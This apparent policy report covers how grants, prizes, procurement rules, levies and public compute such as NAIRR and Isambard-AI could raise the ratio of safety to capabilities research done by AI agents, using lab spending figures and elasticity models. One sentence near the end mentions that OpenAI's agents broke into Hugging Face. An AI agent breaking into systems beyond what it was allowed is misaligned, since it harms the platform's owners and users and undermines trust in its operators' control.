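# Funding, Subsidies and Procurement to Shift AI Research Labor Toward Safety

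## How outside money can shift what AI research labor works on

AI research labor is research work done by AI systems: writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Whoever wants it pays for model usage and computing time, much as an employer pays wages. Some of this labor goes into safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and aligned with what people intend. In the one company breakdown discussed below, far more goes into capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. The companies that build the systems largely decide this split, but governments, philanthropists and other outsiders can try to influence it by subsidising safety research, promising to pay for its results, buying the tools it produces, or taxing AI companies and spending the proceeds on it.

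### What the labor is and what it costs

The typical worker is a coding agent, a language model that can write, run and correct programs on a computer over many steps. A researcher gives the agent a task, such as finding why a training run keeps failing, and checks the result minutes or hours later.

Model usage is the most visible part of the bill. AI companies sell it by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of tokens a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a user at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At the start of the year the median researcher had used agents only modestly. The bill rose even though the price of a given quality of work has been falling fast. *Preparing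 for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates the fall at roughly tenfold a year, from $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a better model in early 2025. Researchers mostly want the newest models, and they find more work for them to do.

Experiments also need hardware. Training or testing a model occupies specialised chips for hours or weeks, whether a person or an agent designed the test. At the largest scale this is very expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The remaining cost is human supervision, because someone has to choose the task, notice when the agent has gone wrong and judge whether the result means anything. In OpenAI's records for the six months to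 July, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

Two laboratory statements of September 2026 show that this labor exists on a serious scale. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. By then its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

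Anthropic followed on 17 September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

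Both companies measured themselves. OpenAI qualifies its claim with "according to our measurements," and Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two weaknesses: laboratories have no standard method for such measurements, and using AI systems to rate AI work can introduce errors. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on eleven weeks of research into Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI accounted for most of the speed-up, chiefly by assisting human researchers, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This outside report makes a large AI contribution more believable, but it does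 not verify the 26% figure. Anthropic also supplied the data and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, redacted parts of the report.

### Tilt: the ratio of safety to capabilities research

Let S be the amount of safety research that AI systems do and C the amount of capabilities research they do. A tilt toward safety is a rise in the ratio S/C. Both amounts can be measured in hours of agent time, dollars or computing time, and the choice of unit matters.

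Anthropic's published figures allow the ratio to be calculated in computing time, though only for one company and one sample week, 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, which makes S/C roughly 6/94, or 0.064. For research done by AI systems, the safety share was about 12%, so the ratio was roughly 0.14. Both ratios are probably underestimates. When compute served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* explains. Some safety research also depends more on human expertise than on chips.

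Sources define "AI R&D" differently. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, uses the term only for work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, while Anthropic's measure also includes safety work. Claude could therefore lead a growing share of "AI R&D" on that measure whether the safety share rose, fell or stayed the same.

Suppose a government halves the price of compute for everyone who does AI research. Safety groups run more experiments, and so do the teams building the next model. If each kind of research grows by 41%, then 6 units of safety work and 94 of capabilities work become about 8.5 and 133, and the ratio of safety to capabilities work is still 0.064. The subsidy has increased safety research without shifting the balance toward it. To shift the balance, a subsidy has to benefit safety work proportionally more than capabilities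 work.

The ratio can also rise without any new safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log and disclose how they use their compute, and illustrates the idea with two imaginary companies. One uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. The other, which has agreed to slow down, uses 20% for capabilities research and 51% to serve customers. Moving from the first pattern to the second would more than triple S/C even if safety compute didn't change. Anyone judging a funding programme therefore needs to know S as well as S/C.

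Whether the ratio of safety to capabilities research or the total amount of safety research matters more depends on how safety problems arise. If each advance in capabilities brings new problems, safety research has to keep pace, so the ratio is the better guide. If a problem needs a fixed amount of work, the total matters more, although faster capabilities research still shortens the time available to do it.

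Measuring either quantity from outside will be hard. Dean and Larsen think that robust auditing could hold the error in compute disclosures to about 6% when companies have strong reasons to game them. Audits with that much error could detect a large cut in capabilities research but could not reliably detect a rise in the safety share from 6% to 7%.

### How each lever acts

Push funding is money or compute that a funder provides before the work begins, such as grants or compute credits (prepaid rights to use cloud hardware or a company's models). Both reduce what a safety experiment costs the group running it, and the funder bears the loss if the experiment fails.

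With pull funding, the funder promises money for a result and pays only on delivery. Prizes work this way, as do advance market commitments, which are binding promises to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it to a stated standard. Pull funding raises the reward for success without lowering the cost of research. Researchers must finance the work until they deliver, so a small group may be unable to compete for money that a large laboratory could easily pursue.

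Procurement creates demand for safety work. If a government department buys only AI systems that have passed an independent safety audit, developers have a commercial reason to pay for audits, and firms have a reason to build better testing tools. Unlike a prize, which usually ends when somebody wins it, a purchasing rule applies again at the next contract.

A levy is a compulsory charge on an activity. The money it raises helps safety research only if somebody spends it there. Some levies also change the cost of what they tax. A charge on each hour of chip time makes every experiment more expensive, including safety experiments unless the law exempts them, whereas a charge on a company's revenue doesn't change the cost of running another experiment. In principle, a government could lower C directly by charging only capabilities research, but it would need a reliable way to distinguish that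 from safety research.

Compute also moves to other work when one use of it becomes harder. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest model, to higher-security computing environments. Over the next week, in the training and experiments OpenAI analysed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. This was a security restriction rather than a tax, and the compute stayed inside one company, but a levy on a narrow category of research could easily cause a similar shift.

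With any kind of funding, the amount spent is a bad measure of how much work it adds. Additionality is the share of the funded work that would not have happened without the funding. Suppose a university group planned to spend $100,000 of its own money on model usage for safety experiments, and a foundation gives it $100,000 in credits. If the group then runs $130,000 worth of experiments, the gift has added $30,000 of work, so its additionality is 30%. The other $70,000 in credits paid for work the group would have done anyway, and the group can spend the money it saved on something else.

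### What halving the price buys

How much a price subsidy adds depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. A common way to write this is

Q = A·p^(−e)

where Q is the quantity of safety labor that a laboratory buys, p is the price it pays, and A stands for everything else that makes the laboratory want safety labor. The exponent e is the price elasticity of demand: when e is 1, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity by about 1%. Push funding works through p. Prizes and purchasing rules work mainly through A, because they make safety results worth more at any given price.

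If credits halve the price, the quantity demanded is multiplied by 2^e, where e is the absolute price elasticity of demand, assumed constant. That is a rise of 41% if e = 0.5 and 183% if e = 1.5.

The difference is even larger for the funder. Suppose a laboratory buys 1,000 hours of agent time for safety research at $20 an hour, and a foundation offers to pay half.

| Elasticity e | Hours after the subsidy | Extra hours | Laboratory and foundation each pay | Foundation's cost per extra hour |
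|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 414 | $14,100 | $34 |
| 1.0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $20 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 1,828 | $28,300 | $15 |

Before the subsidy, the laboratory was paying $20,000. If the elasticity, e, is 0.5, the laboratory's own bill drops by $5,900 and only 29% of the subsidised hours are additional. The foundation then pays $34 for each extra hour, compared with a market price of $20. If e is 1.5, the laboratory spends more of its own money than it did before, and 65% of the hours are additional. The foundation pays exactly the market price for each extra hour when e is 1, more when e is lower, and less when e is higher.

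The value of e is likely to be low where human supervisors are scarce, because a safety project can use agent time only if it has people to direct the agents and check their results. Suppose a day of work uses $600 of agent time, which is OpenAI's median figure, and an assumed $1,400 of a researcher's time. Halving the price of the agents cuts the cost of the day from $2,000 to $1,700, or 15%. A group with a fixed budget that keeps the same mix of agents and people can then do about 18% more work, which corresponds to an e of only 0.23. This assumes the group can hire the extra researchers. If it can't, and it keeps the same mix, it has no use for more agent time and e is zero.

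The laboratories' own accounts support this. Human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article calls this a case of Amdahl's law, in which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. When human work is the bottleneck, a funder may do better to pay for supervisors, or for tools that make checking faster, than for more credits. If agents come to need less supervision, e should rise and credits should buy more.

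METR's study is some evidence against a tight limit. METR found no sign of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further capabilities progress at Anthropic, and staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But self-reports are weak evidence, and METR was looking at progress on well-specified tasks, where a benchmark score can show whether an idea worked. In safety research, experts often have to judge whether a technique will hold up against a more capable model. So it is quite possible that demand for AI labor responds more to price in capabilities research than in safety research.

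If capabilities research responds more to price than safety research does, the earlier example of cheap compute for everyone lowers S/C instead of leaving it unchanged. Halving the price multiplies S/C by 2 raised to the power (e for safety minus e for capabilities), where e is the elasticity. At 0.5 for safety and 1.5 for capabilities, both kinds of research grow but the ratio halves. Even a gap of 0.1 would lower the ratio by about a fifth for every tenfold fall in the price of AI labor, which takes about a year at the pace estimated in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. These elasticities are illustrations, not measurements, but a funder who wants to raise the ratio may first have to offset a drift toward capabilities.

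## How large outside safety funding is beside commercial AI spending

Outside funders' ability to offset that drift depends partly on how much money they have. In 2026 the main philanthropic funders will probably commit between $1 billion and $1.8 billion to AI safety, broadly defined. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan more than $700 billion of capital spending in the same year, but most of it pays for data centres that will serve customers for years. Outside safety funding is small but not trivial compared with what one leading laboratory spends on computing for research, and it may be about as large as what that laboratory spends on computing for safety.

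### What philanthropic funders give

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest outside funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and starting organisations. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The AI figures exclude biosecurity, to which Coefficient committed $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026.

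A grant commitment can cover several years of spending. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. A $68 million grant to Epoch AI covers three years and pays for data on AI progress rather than safety experiments. If the average grant ran for two years, $1 billion committed in 2026 would pay for about $500 million of work a year, plus whatever remained from the smaller grants of earlier years.

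The other funders are much smaller, and their figures are less certain. Apart from Coefficient's own numbers, the table draws on an informal tally from summer 2026, based on public statements and, where those were lacking, guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | $350 million | Growth from January to June, doubled |
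| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | A guess from its early announcements |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Middle of a planned $20–40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | A guess |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | A guess |
| Smaller funds together | about $20 million | about $20 million | Mostly guesses |

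The rows add up to about $0.5 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The tally itself lists $400 million in Coefficient funding for 2025 instead of $351 million. The $400 million is the sum of published grants from two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, so it probably includes policy grants and others that Coefficient leaves out of its narrower total. It excludes any grants Coefficient hasn't published.

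Some money may be counted twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes small grants of its own. Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making fund, gets its first money partly from Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who also finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These overlaps are small beside the total, and the breadth of the safety category matters more. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, also runs a fund concerned with digital minds, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, supports work on the welfare of AI systems as well as on their misuse. Neither reports separately what it spends on making AI systems reliable and controllable.

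The table excludes government funding, such as the support Britain's AI Security Institute gives to outside research through the Alignment Project. Public budgets are hard to add because they often combine research grants with spending on staff, testing and advice to ministers. But even an assumed $200 million of public research grants would raise the 2026 total by only about 11%.

### The OpenAI Foundation's budget

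The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could change these totals more than any other funder. It has announced several large sums, but only part of that money is for safety research, and the amount is unknown.

In mid-2026 the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", according to *Resilience in the age of AI* by Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only model safety counts as safety research in this report. The Foundation hasn't published how the money is split among the four areas, but equal shares would give model safety about $33 million. The tally's $250 million for 2026 is an estimate for the whole programme, so it overstates the safety part. Counting only a quarter of it would cut the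 total for all funders from $1.8 billion to $1.6 billion.

The larger pledges are even harder to assign. Zaremba writes that the Foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and $25 billion "in the years ahead" across AI resilience and life sciences. He doesn't give an end date for the $25 billion or say how it will be split between the two fields.

The Foundation's disclosures since then help only a little. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese business news item from December 2026, reports that the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. That fits its one-year target, but the sum covers all causes. One of the grant rounds it has described in detail, in *Supporting Communities* (2026), gives $50 million to 163 American nonprofits that provide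 local services, arts and journalism. At the start of October, the Foundation still listed Zaremba's essay as its latest news on AI resilience.

The OpenAI Foundation could afford to give far more. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, and the $1 billion it has approved since then is about 0.6% of the stake's value. But nearly all of its wealth is OpenAI equity, so it would have to sell shares or borrow against them to spend much more.

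Separately from the Foundation's funding, OpenAI the company has promised $1 billion for cyberdefence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* describes subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, plus training and technical help, for water utilities, electricity grid operators and other essential services. The money is for protecting organisations against attacks, not for research into safer models.

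### What the companies spend

Capital spending is the easiest commercial figure to find because the large technology companies publish forecasts of it every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. In January the four planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by July the range was $720–745 billion. In October the top of the range fell to $740 billion because Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion after outside suppliers delivered capacity late. The bottom stayed at $720 billion because Meta had raised the bottom of its own range by the same amount. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, but the full-year total is still a forecast.

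One billion dollars is about 0.14% of that total, and $1.8 billion is about 0.25%. Fitzgerald notes that third-quarter spending equalled 84% of the companies' spending in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. Coefficient's $168 million was then about 0.07%, so its share has doubled even though capital spending has nearly tripled. Manifund (2025), a nonprofit funding platform, estimated that the world spent 100 to 1,000 times as much on AI as on AI safety. On the 2026 figures, the four companies' capital spending is roughly 400 times the funders' combined total, which is within Manifund's range, although Manifund's estimate covered all AI spending.

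The AI laboratories' research budgets are a closer comparison, but there is less public evidence about them. Much of it comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its public share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the filing to break down the company's spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, and free access to Claude took at most an estimated $640 million. That left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, compared with about $1.2 billion a year earlier.

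The $5.93 billion is calculated by subtraction and doesn't appear in Anthropic's accounts, and half-year accounts in a prospectus are normally unaudited. The figure also includes the company's everyday use of Claude, so it somewhat overstates research spending. Anthropic says it runs its compute as one shared pool, and it doesn't disclose how it decides the split. Josh You put third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion. If two-thirds of that again went to training, research and internal use, and the fourth quarter matches the third, the 2026 total for those uses will be roughly $19 billion.

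OpenAI's spending on research compute is unknown, but recent reports put an upper limit on it. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* gives third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which implies operating costs of about $21 billion, excluding pay in shares. Those costs include running ChatGPT, salaries and marketing as well as research, so research compute must have cost less than that, perhaps much less. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report from The Information based on unnamed sources. Cash burn is the cash a company uses beyond what it takes in, so it doesn't measure research spending.

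The laboratories' own safety spending is the most relevant figure but also the least certain. Zaremba writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, without giving an amount. In Anthropic's sample week in July, about 6% of its research and development compute went to safety. As a rough estimate, 6% of $5.93 billion is about $360 million for the first half of 2026, and 6% of $19 billion is about $1.1 billion for the year. One week may not represent a year, and the sample probably used a narrower definition of research than the $19 billion estimate. But Anthropic's way of counting shared compute probably makes the 6% too low, and the estimate leaves out the salaries of its safety researchers. There appears to be no comparable public figure for OpenAI, Google or Meta.

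### Which comparison fits which question

The table sets Coefficient's $1 billion and the combined $1.8 billion beside each of these amounts.

| Compared with | Size in 2026 | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four technology companies | about $730 billion | 0.14% | 0.25% |
| Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use | roughly $19 billion | 5% | 9% |
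| Anthropic's own safety compute | roughly $1.1 billion | about 90% | about 160% |

Capital spending is useful for judging the size of the AI industry and how small a levy on it could match philanthropic funding, but it is a poor guide to the balance between safety and capabilities research. Data centres bought in 2026 will operate for years. If the four companies spread the cost over five years, the 2026 purchases would cost about $146 billion a year, and $1 billion would be 0.7% of that annual cost instead of 0.14% of the full amount. Much of the capacity will serve ordinary cloud customers or people using finished AI products rather than capabilities research, and Amazon's total also includes warehouses and delivery.

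The laboratories' research compute is the better comparison for judging whether outside money can change what AI research labor works on. Suppose Anthropic uses $19 billion of research compute in 2026 and its S/C stays at 0.064. If outsiders bought another $1 billion of safety compute and used it equally well, the combined ratio for Anthropic and the outsiders would rise to about 0.12. If two more laboratories had the same research compute and safety share, the same $1 billion would raise the ratio for the whole group only to about 0.08.

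Most outside money, however, pays for researchers, offices, training programmes and policy work rather than compute. Coefficient says it encourages grantees to plan larger compute budgets, but it doesn't say how much of its grant money they spend on compute. If a fifth of the $1 billion went to compute, the ratio for Anthropic and the outsiders together would rise from 0.064 to only about 0.075. The rest could still help by paying supervisors, without whom extra agent time adds little. But comparing total grants with compute spending overstates outside funders' power.

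The more a laboratory spends on safety, the more it could cut in response to outside funding. If Anthropic spends about $1.1 billion a year on safety compute, a 10% cut would remove about $110 million of work, more than Coefficient recommended for Redwood over two years. A funder would therefore want to know how much each laboratory was spending on safety before a grant, but for most laboratories that figure isn't public.

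### The wealth that may follow

Outside safety funding could grow quickly because the founders and employees of AI companies own very valuable shares, and many of them care about AI safety. One informal estimate of how much could go to AI safety is almost $100 billion, mostly from Anthropic shareholders, and another is about $40 billion. Neither estimate comes with a detailed calculation, and both depend on Anthropic keeping its value and on its shareholders giving large amounts and choosing AI safety over other causes.

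Both estimates predate Anthropic's stock listing on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) puts the company's value at its debut at $1.5 trillion. At that value, $100 billion is about 6.7% of the company and $40 billion is about 2.7%. The seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Anthropic Files for Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The pledge would therefore be worth about $12 billion for every 1% of the company they own. That makes either estimate believable, but the money could go to global health or animal welfare as easily as to AI safety.

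So far the listing has mostly brought money to Anthropic. When Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share, existing shareholders were selling only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares offered. They received about $2 billion before fees, while Anthropic received about $79 billion, some of which will presumably pay for more capabilities research. Before the listing, the person who made the $100 billion estimate expected that staff, founders and investors would have to wait until about six months after the listing to sell freely. That would put the first large sales around May 2027.

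OpenAI's shareholders will wait longer, as Interfax-Ukraine reports that a listing is likely in 2027. The company raised $15 billion in November at a value of $1.25 trillion. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list, which only one has done so far. Berger presents this widely quoted figure as a projection from a model, not as a commitment by donors. It covers yearly giving to every cause, from hospitals to universities, whereas the informal $40 billion figure is a one-off sum for AI safety alone.

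Commercial spending will keep rising while donors' money arrives. If donors spent $100 billion evenly over ten years, with no investment gains, they would spend $10 billion a year, about half of Anthropic's estimated research compute in 2026. But Anthropic has agreed to buy far more capacity. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. If two-thirds of that went to training, research and internal use, $10 billion a year from donors would equal about 15% of that portion. The lower estimate of $4 billion a year would equal about 6%, hardly better than the 5% to 9% of 2026.

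Existing safety organisations also couldn't absorb such sums quickly. They use about $1 billion a year, and the analysis behind the $100 billion estimate projects that this will reach only about $2 billion by the time Anthropic's shareholders can sell. Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. Buying AI labor for safety research is one of the few proposed uses that might absorb much more money.

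The donors' wealth also rises and falls with the companies whose work they want to balance. Stan notes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. For example, Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood relies on Coefficient, which is planning for a wave of AI money. If AI shares fell sharply, donors would have less to give, but the laboratories would also struggle to raise money for capabilities research. S/C might then barely change even though total safety research fell. Donors can reduce this dependence by selling some of their shares once the restrictions end and holding the proceeds in other assets.

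## Subsidized compute and model credits

Funders who want safety groups to use more AI research labor often give them compute instead of cash. They may offer time on a public computer, credits with a company that rents out chips, or credits for a company's AI models. People call all three compute support, but only model credits pay directly for work by the leading AI systems.

### Which research each form of support serves

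A public research computer is owned by a government or university and shared by researchers. Successful applicants get an allocation of chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) and submit jobs to a queue. These computers suit research that needs access to the inside of a model. For example, researchers can use them to retrain open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, or for interpretability, the study of what the parts of a model compute. Researchers can't run Claude or ChatGPT on them because Anthropic and OpenAI keep those models on their own systems.

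Cloud hardware credits buy chip-hours from a commercial provider. They serve the same tasks and also let a researcher keep a system running for days, for instance to watch how agents behave in a sealed test environment. Model credits buy tokens, which a safety group can spend on agents that write code and analyse results, or on testing how a company's own model behaves.

| Form of support | What the researcher gets | Work it suits | Main limit |
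|---|---|---|---|
| Public research computer | Chip-hours on a shared machine | Training, retraining and inspecting open-weight models | Queues, and no access to closed models |
| Cloud hardware credits | Chip-hours from a commercial provider | The same work, plus test environments that must stay running | Idle machines still use up credit |
| Model credits | Tokens for one company's models | Coding and analysis by agents; tests of how closed models behave | No view of the model's internal workings |

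Many projects need both tokens and chips. Suppose an agent spends a day writing twenty training experiments, and each experiment needs 100 chip-hours. The tokens cost $600, OpenAI's median daily figure, while the 2,000 chip-hours cost $6,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Model credits would cover only 9% of the bill. A project that only asks a closed model thousands of questions needs model credits, and supercomputer time would help it little.

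### How public research computers share out their time

The main American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), pools computers, cloud credits, models and datasets from agencies and companies rather than relying on a single machine. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, connects researchers with these resources. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, and *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. This mix of contributions lets NAIRR offer all three forms of support.

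NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and had reached about 900 research teams and educators after two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre. GrantExec's listing of the competition for that award, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, specifies that the money covers operations and coordination but not research or new hardware, so how much computing researchers receive still depends on what the partners contribute.

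Researchers apply for time on these contributed resources. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a vendor's blog post rather than an official source, describes a monthly allocation cycle separate from NSF's grant competitions. Its title overstates NAIRR's permanence. NAIRR now has an operator under a five-year award, but MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* notes that the programme still has no permanent legal status, and that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill this year to give it one.

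NSF is also starting a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs for scientific discovery with AI across all disciplines. It will support up to ten hubs at first, with one award per state or region. NSF will pay for coordination, staff training and teaching, and expects states, universities, companies and philanthropists to pool money for the machines.

None of this will give academics the computing power of a leading laboratory. FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* reports that Ellen Zegura, who heads NSF's computing directorate, expects the agency "will be priced out of" the most powerful systems. She wants researchers to have broad access to systems one level down that are still powerful enough for ideas tested on them to move to a larger scale. That is enough for many safety experiments on open-weight models, but less useful for studying problems that appear only in the largest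 models.

Britain's AI Research Resource has its own machines. The largest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with about 5,500 Nvidia GH200 chips, and a smaller one, Dawn, is in Cambridge. Tomás (2025) reports in *UK boosts AI ambitions with $1.3B investment* that the government plans to invest about £1 billion in research computing by 2030 and to expand public capacity at least twentyfold. Running every chip in Isambard-AI all year would supply about 48 million chip-hours, worth roughly $145 million at $3 per chip-hour.

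University researchers and small companies can apply for time on the British machines. The government's Sovereign AI Fund, which backs British AI companies, also gives start-ups access to Isambard-AI. One of them, Cosine, is using it to train a new large language model for coding, according to NVIDIA's *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*. Safety research has at least one advantage, because the government promised its Frontier AI Taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, priority access when it announced its plans for the machines in November 2023. Priority access puts the institute's jobs ahead of others but doesn't reserve a set number of hours for them.

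The European Union runs a larger network through EuroHPC, the body that it and participating countries use to buy supercomputers. By late 2025, EuroHPC had chosen 19 AI Factories, which combine access to a supercomputer with training and technical help. The largest machine in the network, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. Start-ups and small firms can request free computing time for anything from a short trial to a large training run, while scientists apply through a separate route. The industrial route is meant to help European firms build AI products and gives safety groups no priority.

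California's CalCompute still appears to be only a plan. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, calls for a consortium to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report to the legislature by January 2027. This work depends on funding in the state budget. The state's colleges are also considering their own systems. The community colleges have asked for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). College administrators want to avoid depending on one vendor, and some technology leaders expect lower costs and better data security, but neither group gives safety research as a reason.

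### Whether public compute favours safety

Public computers make experiments cheaper for everyone who gets time on them, not only for safety researchers. Their effect on S/C, the ratio of safety to capabilities research, depends on how users divide computing time between the two.

Anthropic's sample week had 6 units of safety work and 94 of capabilities work. Suppose a public programme supplies 10 more units of AI research, all of it additional.

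| Use of the 10 public units | Safety (S) | Capabilities (C) | S/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public programme | 6 | 94 | 0.064 |
| Open to all, 6% goes to safety | 6.6 | 103.4 | 0.064 |
| Open to all, 10% goes to safety | 7 | 103 | 0.068 |
| 30% reserved for safety | 9 | 101 | 0.089 |
| Safety projects only | 16 | 94 | 0.170 |

General access can therefore raise the ratio unintentionally, if applicants do proportionally more safety research than the laboratories do. University researchers may well exceed a threshold as low as 6%. But there appears to be no public figure for the safety share of NAIRR, the British machines or the AI Factories, so outsiders can't check. Time spent on biology or climate models wouldn't count on either side of the ratio.

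The stated aims of these programmes are only weak evidence. One of NAIRR's four goals is to "advance AI interpretability, security and trust". The others are faster discovery, a larger AI workforce and wider use of computing resources. A team studying interpretability has a good case for NAIRR time, but so does a team trying to make models train faster. In Britain, Cosine's training run is the kind of work that adds to C.

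A reserved share would favour safety more reliably, but it could add less than the amount reserved. If safety groups already use 12% of a machine and the government reserves 20% for them, their share rises by at most 8 percentage points. The government would need to measure the existing share to know how much a reserve had added.

Even a small share of a large public machine would be a big increase in the compute available to independent safety groups. One-tenth of Isambard-AI's time is 4.8 million chip-hours a year, about seven times the yearly output of the Center for AI Safety's cluster (described below). That would still be small compared with the laboratories' compute. Even if Isambard-AI were used only for safety, its compute would be worth about 13% of the roughly $1.1 billion that Anthropic may be spending on safety compute this year.

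### NVIDIA's pledge to British safety research

The largest private offer of compute for outside safety research comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. On 14 October 2026, it promised British researchers computing worth $50 million a year for five years, or $250 million in total, to study the safety and security of AI agents. Most of the compute will go to the wider British safety and security community, and an unspecified part will support three university groups.

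The Oxford-led British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) works on AI systems that learn, adapt and operate alongside people. The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI models and easier ways to build and use them. Imperial College London will work on safety engineering and robotics. The pledge restricts the compute to safety and security, but designing new kinds of model is not obviously safety research. How far the pledge raises S/C will depend on which of these groups' projects qualify and how much compute they get.

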